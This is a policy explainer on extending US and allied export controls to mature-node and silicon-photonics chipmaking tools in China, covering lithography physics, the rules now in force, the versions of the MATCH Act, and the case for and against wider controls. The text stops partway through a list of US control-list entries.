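# The costs of extending export controls to mature-node and photonic chipmaking tools

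## What are mature-node and photonic tools, and which are controlled today?

Export controls on chipmaking tools require companies to get a government licence before selling the machines to certain countries or buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's production of advanced chips, especially those that run artificial intelligence. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other large toolmakers, have adopted similar rules. Most machines for making older kinds of chip remain on sale. Members of Congress want to change that, notably through a 2026 bill called the MATCH Act, and a further extension could cover the machines that make optical chips. The cost of extending the controls depends on what they already cover, and understanding them requires some knowledge of how a fab (a chip factory) works.

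Chips are made on wafers, which are thin disks of silicon. Each wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines, which add and remove material until the circuits are complete. These tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Many machines cost $5–10 million each, and the most expensive cost nearly $400 million.

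### Nodes

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and name each one by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Smaller nodes fit more transistors on a chip, and each transistor needs less power. The length once matched a real dimension but no longer does. On a typical "7 nm" chip, the most closely spaced wires are about 40 nm apart, measured centre to centre.

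The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sorts chips into three bands by process node. Advanced logic chips, meaning processors as opposed to memory, are those at or below 16/14 nm, such as smartphone processors and AI accelerators. Foundational chips run from there up to 40 nm and include Wi-Fi chips, display drivers and many of the microcontrollers in newer cars. Legacy chips are those above 40 nm, including power-management chips, sensors and the simple controllers in appliances and factory equipment. "Mature-node" covers both the foundational and legacy bands. Mature-node chips are often cheaper and more durable than advanced ones, and the committee expects them to remain ubiquitous in weapons, surveillance systems, cars and consumer goods.

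Memory fits the scheme less well. The committee counts NAND flash (the storage in phones and drives) as advanced from 128 layers upward and DRAM (working memory) as advanced at roughly 18 nm and below, and it puts all other memory under legacy, with no middle band. US officials have already had to redraw the DRAM line once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) dropped the 18 nm test in favour of limits on cell area and memory density, because fabs could pack in much more memory without ever crossing the old threshold. (The Bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls.)

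### The machines

ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking tools. The Dutch firm ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Its scanners project a circuit pattern through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon still hold a significant share of lithography at legacy nodes.

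Deposition tools lay down thin films of metal or insulator. Etching tools cut the printed pattern into those films, and cleaning tools wash away the residue between steps. Two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan in much of this market. Tokyo Electron also makes the machines that coat and develop the light-sensitive layer. KLA, also American, specialises in inspection and measurement tools, which catch defects before the fab does more work on a bad wafer.

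Lithography tools differ most sharply from node to node, while other families of equipment are harder to divide. Some deposition equipment is needed only for advanced chips, such as tools for certain kinds of cobalt plating, but many machines work at any node. BIS's first big rule, in October 2022, covered equipment "capable of" a particular way of filling gaps with cobalt or tungsten. One commenter pointed out that fabs had been using chemical vapour deposition for tungsten at 90 nm and above for more than two decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) responded a year later by narrowing the entry to equipment designed for a more tightly specified process. Any control on mature-node tools would face the same difficulty in reverse, since a machine for making car chips may also be one that an advanced fab wants.

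### Why a 28 nm scanner can make 7 nm chips

A textbook formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure.

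The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light. Dry DUV scanners have air between the lens and the wafer, which limits the NA to about 0.93 and makes the minimum half-pitch about 52 nm. Immersion DUV scanners have a film of water there instead, which allows an NA of 1.35 and reduces the minimum half-pitch to about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nm light, so their minimum half-pitch is about 10 nm even with an NA of only 0.33. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and it has never sold one to China.

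On a 28 nm chip the tightest wires repeat about every 90 nm, a half-pitch of 45 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one pass. A 7 nm chip needs a half-pitch of about 20 nm, which no DUV machine can print in one pass. A fab can still make these lines by multi-patterning, in which it prints every other line, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. In a common variant, the fab exposes the wafer once, deposits a film along both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow lines in place of one wide one.

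Fabs can use the same immersion scanner for single exposures or multiple patterning. Multiple patterning depends on how accurately the scanner lines up one exposure with the last, and US rules use this accuracy to separate newer immersion models from older ones. It also requires extra exposures, deposition and etching, which create more chances to ruin a wafer. Because the fab needs more deposition and etching tools for these steps, controls on those tools can limit production of chips that lithography controls alone would not stop.

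China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7 nm chips without EUV, but working without it severely limits output. IAPS expects China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies in 2026. Chinese fabs have depended on foreign immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips, though China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) relayed a report in July that a Chinese company had begun to produce its own scanners.

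### Silicon photonics

Silicon photonics is the manufacture of chips that carry or process signals as light, using silicon wafers and mostly ordinary chipmaking tools. The light travels along narrow silicon channels called waveguides. Modulators encode data in it, and detectors convert it back into electric current. Silicon emits light poorly, so the laser is usually made from another material. The best-known products are the transceivers that link computers in data centres over optical fibre. A waveguide is typically 400 to 500 nm wide, much wider than the features of a modern transistor, so photonic fabs can work largely with mature-node equipment, including DUV scanners. The US definition of an advanced-node chip covers logic, DRAM and NAND, but not photonic chips. A Chinese photonics fab that shares no site or owner with an advanced one can therefore buy tools under much the same export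 rules as a maker of car chips.

### The rules in force

Western governments restricted exports of chipmaking tools during the Cold War, and in 1996 those controls became part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact of more than forty states. The pact works by consensus and Russia is a member, which limits its use for new controls. The United States has since worked through its own rules and direct talks with allies. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners to China.

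In its October 2022 rule, BIS began requiring licences for a set of tools essential to advanced-node production. It also restricted other US goods bound for Chinese fabs that make advanced chips or Chinese companies developing chipmaking tools, and it limited the help Americans may give to advanced fabs. BIS described the rule as a scalpel, but many companies and groups that commented found it surprisingly broad. Many also objected that the United States was acting alone while foreign competitors could supply similar machines.

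The October 2023 rule added more types of tool and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to every country under a US arms embargo. Ordinarily, a foreign-made product comes under US export law only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, but the rule also cut that share to zero for one class of DUV scanner. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, interprets this change as a way to force the Netherlands to align with US controls.

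The largest package came in December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that it added controls on 24 types of tool and three types of software. It also reports 140 additions to the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors.

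Japan and the Netherlands run their own licensing. Japan has required licences for 23 types of tool since July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring licences for newer immersion scanners in September 2023, and a year later took over the licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. According to Rhodium Group, both countries already controlled most of the advanced tools on the US list by the time of the December 2024 package. The remaining friction was over how strictly they issue licences and whether their companies may keep servicing machines already in Chinese fabs.

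### Buyers, countries and foreign-made tools

These rules combine country-wide controls, which restrict a type of tool for every buyer in China, with entity-based controls, which restrict sales to a particular company or fab and can cover even ordinary equipment. Country-wide controls are easier to enforce because a customs officer only has to identify the machine. Entity-based controls leave the rest of the market open, but the seller has to know who the buyer really is and what the buyer will make.

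It can be hard to find out whether a fab makes advanced chips. Some Chinese companies have placed a nominally older-node fab beside an advanced one and joined the two with a "wafer bridge". BIS now presumes that advanced production takes place in both buildings unless the exporter can show otherwise. Since December 2024, an exception has allowed a listed fab that makes no advanced-node chips to receive legacy equipment if BIS has named the fab as eligible. One company qualified when the exception began. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the tool for advanced chips.

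Foreign-made tools come under US authority through the foreign direct product rule, which treats a product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment as partly American. The December 2024 version extends this to any tool on its lists that contains a component made in a plant with major American equipment. That component can be a chip, and BIS has found American machines so common in the world's fabs that it presumes every chip was made using at least one. The rule therefore covers any listed tool that contains a chip, as nearly all modern tools do.

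Under the rule, BIS requires a licence to send any of a short list of advanced tools anywhere in China. For a much longer list, which includes many machines used at any node, it requires one only when the buyer is among sixteen fabs and research centres that work closely with Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

Japan and the Netherlands are largely exempt from both. BIS justifies the exemption on the grounds that the exempted governments belong to the international control regimes and have the legal power to restrict key tools themselves. Rhodium Group describes the exemption as conditional in practice, because Washington expects equivalent controls in return and could withdraw it from a country that didn't adopt them. South Korea and Singapore had no such controls in December 2024, and their toolmakers came under US licensing. A Dutch or Japanese company still needs a US licence to ship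 the sixteen tools, including those that help a DUV line with multi-patterning, from a factory in a third country outside a group of close US partners.

A Chinese buyer can therefore be off limits to an American toolmaker but open to its foreign rival. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that foreign toolmakers sold much more than American ones to companies that were under US restrictions at the time.

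### The Hua Hong letters and the latest rules

The most recent US action on tools named two fabs. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on 28 April 2026 that the Commerce Department had sent letters the previous week telling at least a handful of suppliers to halt certain shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. Such "is-informed" letters impose a licence requirement on the companies that receive them, without the lengthy process of writing a rule. Only some later become general regulations.

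The case shows that a fab's node label is a poor guide to the work done there. The website of Hua Hong's contract-manufacturing arm describes Fab 6 in Shanghai, one of the two sites, as a 28/22 nm plant. Reuters' sources said the company began developing a 7 nm process there in 2025, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, and planned to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. The other site, Fab 8a, was apparently still under construction. One of the sources said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars. Hua Hong might replace some of the tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the letters but told Reuters that they would have no effect unless they also covered what US toolmakers ship from overseas subsidiaries.

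Two other measures from this period do not change the list of controlled tools. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder to buy tools through a sister firm, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. The second measure, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips and remote access to them through overseas data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists four changes, none of them to tool controls.

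### What China can still buy

As of early December 2026, export controls depend on both the machine and the buyer. "Restricted buyers" in the table are companies on the Entity List and fabs that make advanced-node chips.

| Tool | Ordinary mature-node fab in China | Restricted buyers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | No sales | No sales |
| Newer immersion DUV scanners | Licence required | Licence required |
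| Older immersion DUV scanners | Sales continue, some models under Dutch licence | US and Dutch restrictions apply |
| Dry DUV scanners | Open | US suppliers of parts or tools need a licence; allied sales depend on allied rules |
| Deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection tools on the country-wide list | Licence required | Licence required |
| Other deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection tools | Open | US suppliers need a licence; allied sales depend on allied rules |

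A Chinese fab that is not on any list and makes no advanced-node chips can therefore buy dry DUV scanners, older immersion scanners, and any deposition, etching, cleaning or inspection tool outside the country-wide list. Many of these tools would work equally well on an advanced line. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, and most of its dry scanners in both 2023 and 2024.

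## What would wider controls cover, and why do supporters want them?

The House Select Committee on the CCP made the broadest proposal for closing these gaps in 2025, when it recommended country-wide controls on every tool that processes 300 mm wafers, the largest size in commercial use. Chipmakers use 300 mm wafers for nearly all memory and for most logic chips from about 90 nm downward, while many power chips, sensors and older analogue chips still come from 200 mm lines. A 300 mm rule would therefore cut off almost every new Chinese logic or memory fab from these tools, including fabs that make only display drivers or car microcontrollers. It would also be easy to apply, because wafer size is part of a tool's specification.

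In testimony to Congress in November 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations asked for a narrower measure, country-wide limits on tools capable of advanced-node production. An April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, similarly proposes thresholds based on what a tool can do. It also proposes limits on servicing the machines that Chinese fabs already own.

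In principle, a capability threshold exempts any machine that is useful only at older nodes, but how many machines it exempts depends on the type of tool. Scanners have a natural dividing line between dry and immersion machines. Most etching and deposition tools have no such line, as BIS found with its 2022 entry on tungsten equipment. A broad capability rule could be close to the committee's 300 mm rule, while a narrow one might add little to the present list.

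### The MATCH Act as introduced

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party.

Within 60 days of the bill's enactment, the Commerce and State departments would list the tools and Chinese facilities that warrant control, while asking allied governments to adopt matching restrictions. After 150 days, the departments would have to certify that every allied country making the listed tools had adopted those restrictions. If any had not, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that country's tools, either directly or by restricting the American components inside them. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

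A tool qualifies for the list if no "country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, makes an equivalent in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The idea is to control only what China cannot replace. The April bill doesn't leave the whole list to that test, however. It names some tools outright:

- everything that already needs a licence for any buyer in China;
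- all immersion DUV scanners, however accurately they line up one exposure with the next;
- tools for cobalt deposition, for cryogenic etching (used to cut very deep holes in flash memory) and for the vertical connections that run through stacked chips;
- presumptively, everything in three entries of the US control list, numbered 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, unless the departments decide otherwise.

The last item, entry 3B993, would have extended the bill furthest into mature-node production. It is on the longer list that BIS currently applies to foreign-made tools only when the buyer is one of the sixteen Huawei-linked fabs and research centres. The bill would have made it a country-wide control by default.

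The bill also restricts exports based on the buyer. It would block all tools and parts that the US can control, whatever their node, from going to any Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips, or to any facility tied to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker. The ties include past ownership, joint ventures and research agreements, so a mature-node fab could lose access to foreign tools because of a research contract with a Chinese toolmaker. The policy would be to deny licenses for both sales and servicing.

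Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill on 13 April with three co-sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) keeps the 150-day deadline and the 90-day waiver. It also defines when a Chinese tool counts as an equivalent. Advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern would have to rate the Chinese tool at least as highly as the market leader's, after weighing cost, speed, reliability and precision. Output would also have to be large enough to meet 75% of current demand from those countries. Under this demanding standard, a Chinese machine that serves local 28 nm fabs well would fail if a Taiwanese fab would not consider buying one for an advanced line, and the foreign equivalent would stay under control.

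### The April narrowing

Baumgartner replaced the bill's text less than three weeks after introducing it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the replacement and approved the bill on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies 240 days, with one extension of up to 60. It also softens the licensing policy from denial to a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse by default but an exporter can argue for an exception. Servicing would need a licence, with no presumption for or against approval.

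The substitute also has a shorter tool list. It keeps entries 3B001 and 3B002, along with equipment that already faces a presumption of denial. It keeps only one sub-entry of 3B993, 3B993.f.1, and sets aside one of its technical parameters. The sub-entry describes immersion-class scanners, and the parameter appears to be the accuracy limit that separates older models from newer ones. If so, the bill still covers every immersion scanner, while the rest of the longer list drops out of the statutory minimum. That fits press accounts such as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), published in late November, which describes the bill's targets as immersion DUV systems and support for machines already delivered.

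The substitute dropped Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of companies and removed the clause on joint ventures and research agreements. It dropped Hua Hong around the time the Commerce Department was sending letters to stop shipments to two of the company's fabs. The substitute would still cover a Hua Hong site "engaged in the production" of advanced-node chips, but the company might argue that a fab only developing a 7 nm process was not yet engaged in production.

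In June, Baumgartner offered the bill again as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) makes smaller changes. It directs the departments to consult allies when drawing up the list and lets them keep their certifications confidential. It also compares Chinese tools with those sold by American and allied companies, whereas the earlier texts compared them with the global market leader's. That may make it slightly easier for a Chinese tool to count as an equivalent, since not every allied product is the best of its kind.

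| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence-bill amendment, 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion scanners | All | All | All, on the reading above | All, on the reading above |
| Other tools in the statutory minimum | Tools already under China-wide licence; some etching and deposition tools; 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 by default | Tools already under China-wide licence; some etching and deposition tools; 3B993 by default | 3B001 and 3B002; items already under presumption of denial | 3B001 and 3B002 |
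| Companies covered besides advanced fabs | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their partners | Same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if under US restrictions; Chinese toolmakers | Same as the substitute |
| Sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Denial | Denial | Licence required | Licence required |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years | Five years |

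### Where the bill stands, and which deadline applies

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so sponsors of other measures often try to attach them to it. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to attach three export-control measures aimed at China, two of which concern AI chips. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October. The two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

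Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that his was the last approval needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might miss the defence bill and be delayed until the next year. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington that week to lobby against it. As of 8 December 2026, the bill is not law.

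Faisal and EconoTimes both report that allies would have 150 days, while the April House text and the latest one, from June, give them 240. Both bills contained the 150-day figure when first introduced, but Faisal seems unlikely to have taken it from an old version, because the same article describes a change made during the negotiations. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, whereas an earlier draft had banned that work. The negotiators seem to have combined the Senate's deadline with the House's softer rule on servicing. The leaders had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on 4 December, so 150 days is the best available reading of the current version.

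With their waivers, the 150-day version could run to 240 days and the 240-day version to 300, which would narrow the gap between them from 90 days to 60.

### How far the bill reaches mature-node fabs

On the June text, the bill would affect mature-node production in China in four ways.

The bill's most direct measure is its ban on immersion scanners. Without them, a new 28 nm line would have to print its tightest layers by multi-patterning on dry scanners, which costs more and ruins more wafers. The ban would therefore mainly affect the lower end of the foundational band, around 28 to 40 nm. Production at 65 nm and above can generally rely on dry scanners, which the bill does not name.

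The bill could reach much further by covering fabs based on who owns them. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips, but much of its capacity is at mature nodes. The April substitute applies to any facility of a listed company "that is restricted by end-user or end-use U.S. controls" at the start of 2026, and the June text has nearly the same wording. The quoted phrase could describe either the company or the facility. If it describes the company, every SMIC fab would lose access to foreign tools of all kinds, but if it describes the facility, SMIC's unrestricted mature-node fabs could keep buying foreign tools to expand their capacity.

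The third route is servicing. The bill's country-wide controls include a licence requirement for servicing the listed tools anywhere in China. The supplier of an immersion scanner at an ordinary car-chip fab would therefore need a licence for installation, calibration, repairs, software updates, training and even remote troubleshooting. Existing fabs that belong to companies based outside China are exempt, so a Korean or Taiwanese plant already operating there could carry on as before, but a new one could not.

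The departments would repeat their review every year and could add any tool that meets the test for irreplaceability. A dry scanner might well qualify, depending on how officials judge China's own machines. The departments must also consider components such as deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and the power generators used in etching tools. Because the bill treats every Chinese toolmaker as a covered facility, it would also cut off parts that those companies put into mature-node machines.

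None of the four texts mentions photonic chips. The bill would cover a Chinese photonics fab only if the fab sought a listed tool or belonged to a covered company. The Select Committee's 300 mm rule would cover any photonics line that uses wafers of that size.

### The argument from diversion

All four versions of the bill justify controls on the grounds that advanced computing has military value. The reasoning is that a Chinese fab can buy a tool for mature-node chips and then use it to make advanced ones, or pass it to a neighbouring fab that will. Examples are Hua Hong's reported 7 nm project and the "wafer bridges" between paired fabs.

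The AEI report puts numbers on this for immersion scanners. ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024, and about 70% went to China. Each can make about 2.4 million exposures a year, where one exposure means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine. A 7 nm wafer needs 80 or more such passes. Those figures give an upper limit on what a single year's shipments could produce:

1. 129 × 0.70 ≈ 90 scanners
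2. 90 × 2.4 million ≈ 216 million exposures a year
3. 216 million ÷ 80 ≈ 2.7 million wafers a year, or about 225,000 a month

That would be far more 7 nm capacity than China has built. But the second step is generous, because 2.4 million exposures a year means about 275 wafers an hour, year-round, without stopping. ASML rates some of its immersion scanners at roughly that speed under standard test conditions. In a working fab, a scanner stops for maintenance, waits for wafers, runs test patterns and repeats exposures that went wrong. If it is available 90% of the time and averages 75% of its rated speed during that time, it would make about 1.6 million exposures a year, and the total would fall to around 150,000 wafers a month. If each wafer also needs 100 passes instead of 80, the total would be about 120,000.

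However, assuming that all 80 passes require an immersion scanner understates the possible output. A fab can print the coarser layers on dry machines, which leaves more immersion time for the fine layers.

Yield, the share of chips that work, makes a larger difference. The calculation counts wafers that go through the fab, but many of the chips on them will be faulty, especially with multi-patterning. As a rough illustration, if each pass left 99% of the chips intact, only 45% would survive 80 passes (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). If each pass left 99.5% intact, 67% would survive, or about 50% more working chips. Real fabs can correct some mistakes before they become permanent, so the actual effect is smaller, but the number of wafers alone is a poor guide to the number of usable AI chips.

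The least realistic assumption is that every scanner goes to 7 nm production. Chinese memory makers use immersion scanners too, as do 28 nm fabs and the foreign-owned plants in China. Supporters of wider controls don't need that assumption, because diverting even a few scanners to 7 nm production would matter. A line the size of Hua Hong's reported project, at say 3,000 wafers a month and 80 passes per wafer, would need about 2.9 million exposures a year. Two scanners could supply them, even at the reduced rate of 1.6 million per machine. A line of 50,000 wafers a month would need about 30 scanners, a third of what China received in 2024. These are minimums, since a fab needs spare machines and cannot balance its work perfectly.

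The same arithmetic weakens the case for banning only new sales. If a few scanners can support a 7 nm line, China already has plenty, and fabs could still reassign the machines they own if deliveries ended. AEI therefore has good reason to pair its thresholds with limits on servicing. The arithmetic also suggests that scanner time is not the main constraint on Chinese AI chips today, since Chinese output is still very small by IAPS's estimate, despite years of importing immersion scanners. Poor yields, shortages of advanced memory and controls on other tools are likelier explanations. A ban on immersion scanners would be most useful for preventing a large expansion later, once Chinese fabs had solved those problems.

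### The argument from Chinese dominance

The second argument concerns mature-node chips themselves. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, estimated in 2023 that China had about 30% of the world's contract-manufacturing capacity at mature nodes. Its forecasts of that share for 2027, made within a few months of each other, ranged from 33% to 39%.

Supporters of controls fear that state-backed Chinese fabs will sell at prices their competitors cannot match. Western, Japanese and Taiwanese companies would then stop investing in older nodes, and buyers would gradually lose alternative suppliers. Beijing could cut off supplies in a crisis, and the damage could far exceed the value of the chips. During the 2021 shortage, carmakers had to leave nearly finished vehicles standing because they lacked inexpensive chips. Replacing a supplier is slow because a carmaker or weapons maker has to test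 each new chip before relying on it. Many buyers would not know how exposed they were. About half of the American companies the Commerce Department surveyed in 2024 could not say whether their products contained chips from Chinese fabs.

Capacity is an imperfect measure of this danger. A large part of China's output goes into goods for its own market, and foreign companies own some of the capacity there. A 35% share also doesn't show how supply differs between products. Buyers might have many suppliers for one type of chip and almost none outside China for another. To make a convincing case for tool controls on these grounds, supporters would have to show which chips China is close to dominating and which machines the fabs need to make them.

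The MATCH Act is poorly suited to reducing dependence on Chinese mature-node chips. None of its versions mentions that dependence, and its statutory list mainly affects production at around 28 to 40 nm. Many of the power chips, sensors and simple controllers whose shortage can stop a car assembly line are made with older processes, which need no immersion scanner. The Select Committee's 300 mm rule would slow Chinese expansion across a much wider range of processes, although it too would miss chips made on 200 mm wafers.

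Tool controls also limit only the growth of capacity. They would not remove the 30% or so that China had in 2023, and fabs have a strong incentive to buy tools before a deadline. To address this, the bill would require the government to certify, before extending the deadline for allies, that the extra time was worth the risk of further stockpiling, and to tell Congress what it had done to prevent it.

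## Can photonic tools be controlled separately from ordinary chipmaking tools?

Photonic tools cannot be controlled separately for most of the process, because a silicon photonics line uses the same scanners, etchers and implanters as a fab that makes car chips. The machines specific to photonics are mainly those that grow and attach lasers, connect optical fibres and test the result, so a control aimed only at photonics would have to target those machines.

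### From wafer to waveguide

A photonic chip usually starts as a silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafer, which has a thin layer of silicon, commonly 220 nm thick, on top of a layer of glass. Light stays in the silicon because glass has a much lower refractive index. To make the wafer, a supplier typically implants hydrogen into one silicon wafer, bonds it face down to a second, oxidised wafer and splits the first along the implanted layer. This takes a high-current ion implanter, a bonder and a polisher. None of these tools is specific to a particular node, and phones also use radio chips built on the same kind of wafer.

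The fab then prints the waveguides with a DUV scanner or stepper, which can be an old model. *Foundry compatible, efficient wafer-scale manufacturing* (2024) describes high-quality waveguides made in silicon nitride, a common alternative to silicon, using a 248 nm stepper that resolves features of 180 nm.

Next, a plasma etcher cuts away the material around each waveguide, stopping partway in some places. *Integrated GHz silicon photonic interconnect with micrometer-scale modulators and detectors* (2009) describes an early laboratory process in which researchers left a 50 nm slab of silicon around the modulator so that they could form a diode there. A voltage across the diode changes how fast light travels through the silicon, which is how the modulator writes data onto the beam. Ordinary implanters make the diode, and ordinary deposition tools add the metal wiring.

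### Why features of hundreds of nanometres are enough

Most data-centre links use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,310 or 1,550 nm in air. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.48, which shortens the longer of these to

1,550 nm ÷ 3.48 ≈ 445 nm

A waveguide has to be roughly that wide. In a much narrower one, the light spreads into the glass, and in a much wider one, it can travel in several patterns at once, which blurs the signal. A designer with an EUV scanner would therefore still draw the waveguide at about that width.

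The finest regular structures are usually gratings, which reflect light when their lines repeat every half-wavelength. Part of the light travels in the glass, which lowers the effective index to around 2.4. For 1,550 nm light, the lines therefore repeat every 1,550 ÷ (2 × 2.4) ≈ 320 nm, a half-pitch of 160 nm. A dry 193 nm scanner can in principle reach a half-pitch of 52 nm, and a good 248 nm machine about 78 nm.

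Better lithography still helps, because light scatters off bumps a few nanometres high on the waveguide's walls. The loss from scattering grows roughly with the square of the bumps' height, so halving their height removes about three-quarters of that loss. Roughness is typically the largest source of loss in a straight waveguide, according to *Wafer-scale waveguide sidewall roughness scattering loss characterization by image processing* (2025), and the side walls are much rougher than the top surface.

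The benefit is greatest in delicate structures. In earlier experiments, photonic crystal waveguides, which guide light between rows of tiny holes, typically lost about 10 dB per component, so a tenth of the light got through. *Deep UV photolithography enhanced geometric homogeneity for low loss photonic crystal waveguides* (2021) reports a loss of about 2 dB, which lets about 63% through, for devices made on a commercial foundry's 300 mm line. According to the paper, DUV lithography made the shapes more uniform and better etching made the walls smoother.

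Printing accuracy also matters because many designs use small silicon rings that each pick out one colour of light. An error of 1 nm in the width of a ring's waveguide shifts that colour's wavelength by about 1 nm, which can be more than the gap between neighbouring channels. Newer scanners get closer to the target width, but a fab without them can correct each ring with a tiny heater, which uses some power. The fab can also make up for some roughness after printing. The 2024 silicon nitride process, for example, used a hard mask and added oxygen during etching to keep the side walls smooth. A ban on immersion scanners would probably make some Chinese photonic chips less efficient but would not stop a fab from making them.

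### Detectors, lasers and fibres

Silicon is transparent at these wavelengths, so the detectors need another material, usually germanium. A fab grows it on the silicon in an epitaxial reactor, which deposits atoms that extend the crystal beneath. Ordinary chip fabs use similar reactors to grow silicon-germanium, which strains the silicon in certain transistors and makes them faster. *Resonance-enhanced waveguide-coupled silicon-germanium detector* (2016) describes a detector that absorbs light with the silicon-germanium already available in a standard 45 nm electronics process. It worked at 1,177 nm, a shorter wavelength than most data-centre links use, so it was not a direct replacement for germanium.

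Making the laser is the step that differs most from ordinary chipmaking. Its light comes from a compound semiconductor such as indium phosphide, which manufacturers grow by metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD) or molecular beam epitaxy (MBE). Factories for LEDs and some radio chips also use the equipment for these methods, but a silicon logic fab has little need for it.

A company can buy finished lasers and mount them with a precise die bonder, or it can bond indium phosphide to the silicon wafer and process the two together. The second method is hard to do in volume. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel says it is the only high-volume fab for 12-inch InP*, reported Intel's claim in October that no other fab could supply indium phosphide silicon photonics at scale on 12-inch (300 mm) wafers. According to Saleem, in *China Claims A Breakthrough In Silicon Photonics*, JFS, a Chinese state-funded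 laboratory in Wuhan, has lit a laser integrated with a silicon chip, but this is still far from a production process.

Finally, the manufacturer has to connect the chip to optical fibres. The fibre's core, which carries the light, is about 9 micrometres wide, some twenty times the width of the waveguide it must feed. An alignment machine moves the fibre to where the most light gets through and fixes it there. This equipment is specific to photonics, but China is not short of it. Yole Group's *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* puts China ahead in much of the high-volume assembly and testing of optical modules, and the Chinese company RoboTechnik owns ficonTEC, a German maker of alignment and test machines.

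### What the US control list already covers

Some of these tools already need a licence. The Commerce Control List, which the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations) keeps up to date, has several relevant items under entry 3B001:

- MOCVD reactors for compound semiconductors (3B001.a.2) and molecular beam epitaxy equipment (a.3)
- epitaxial equipment that can grow any material other than silicon to a uniformity better than ±2.5% across 75 mm (a.1), which on its plain wording includes reactors for germanium
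- implanters built for high-current hydrogen implants, the kind used to make SOI wafers (b.2)
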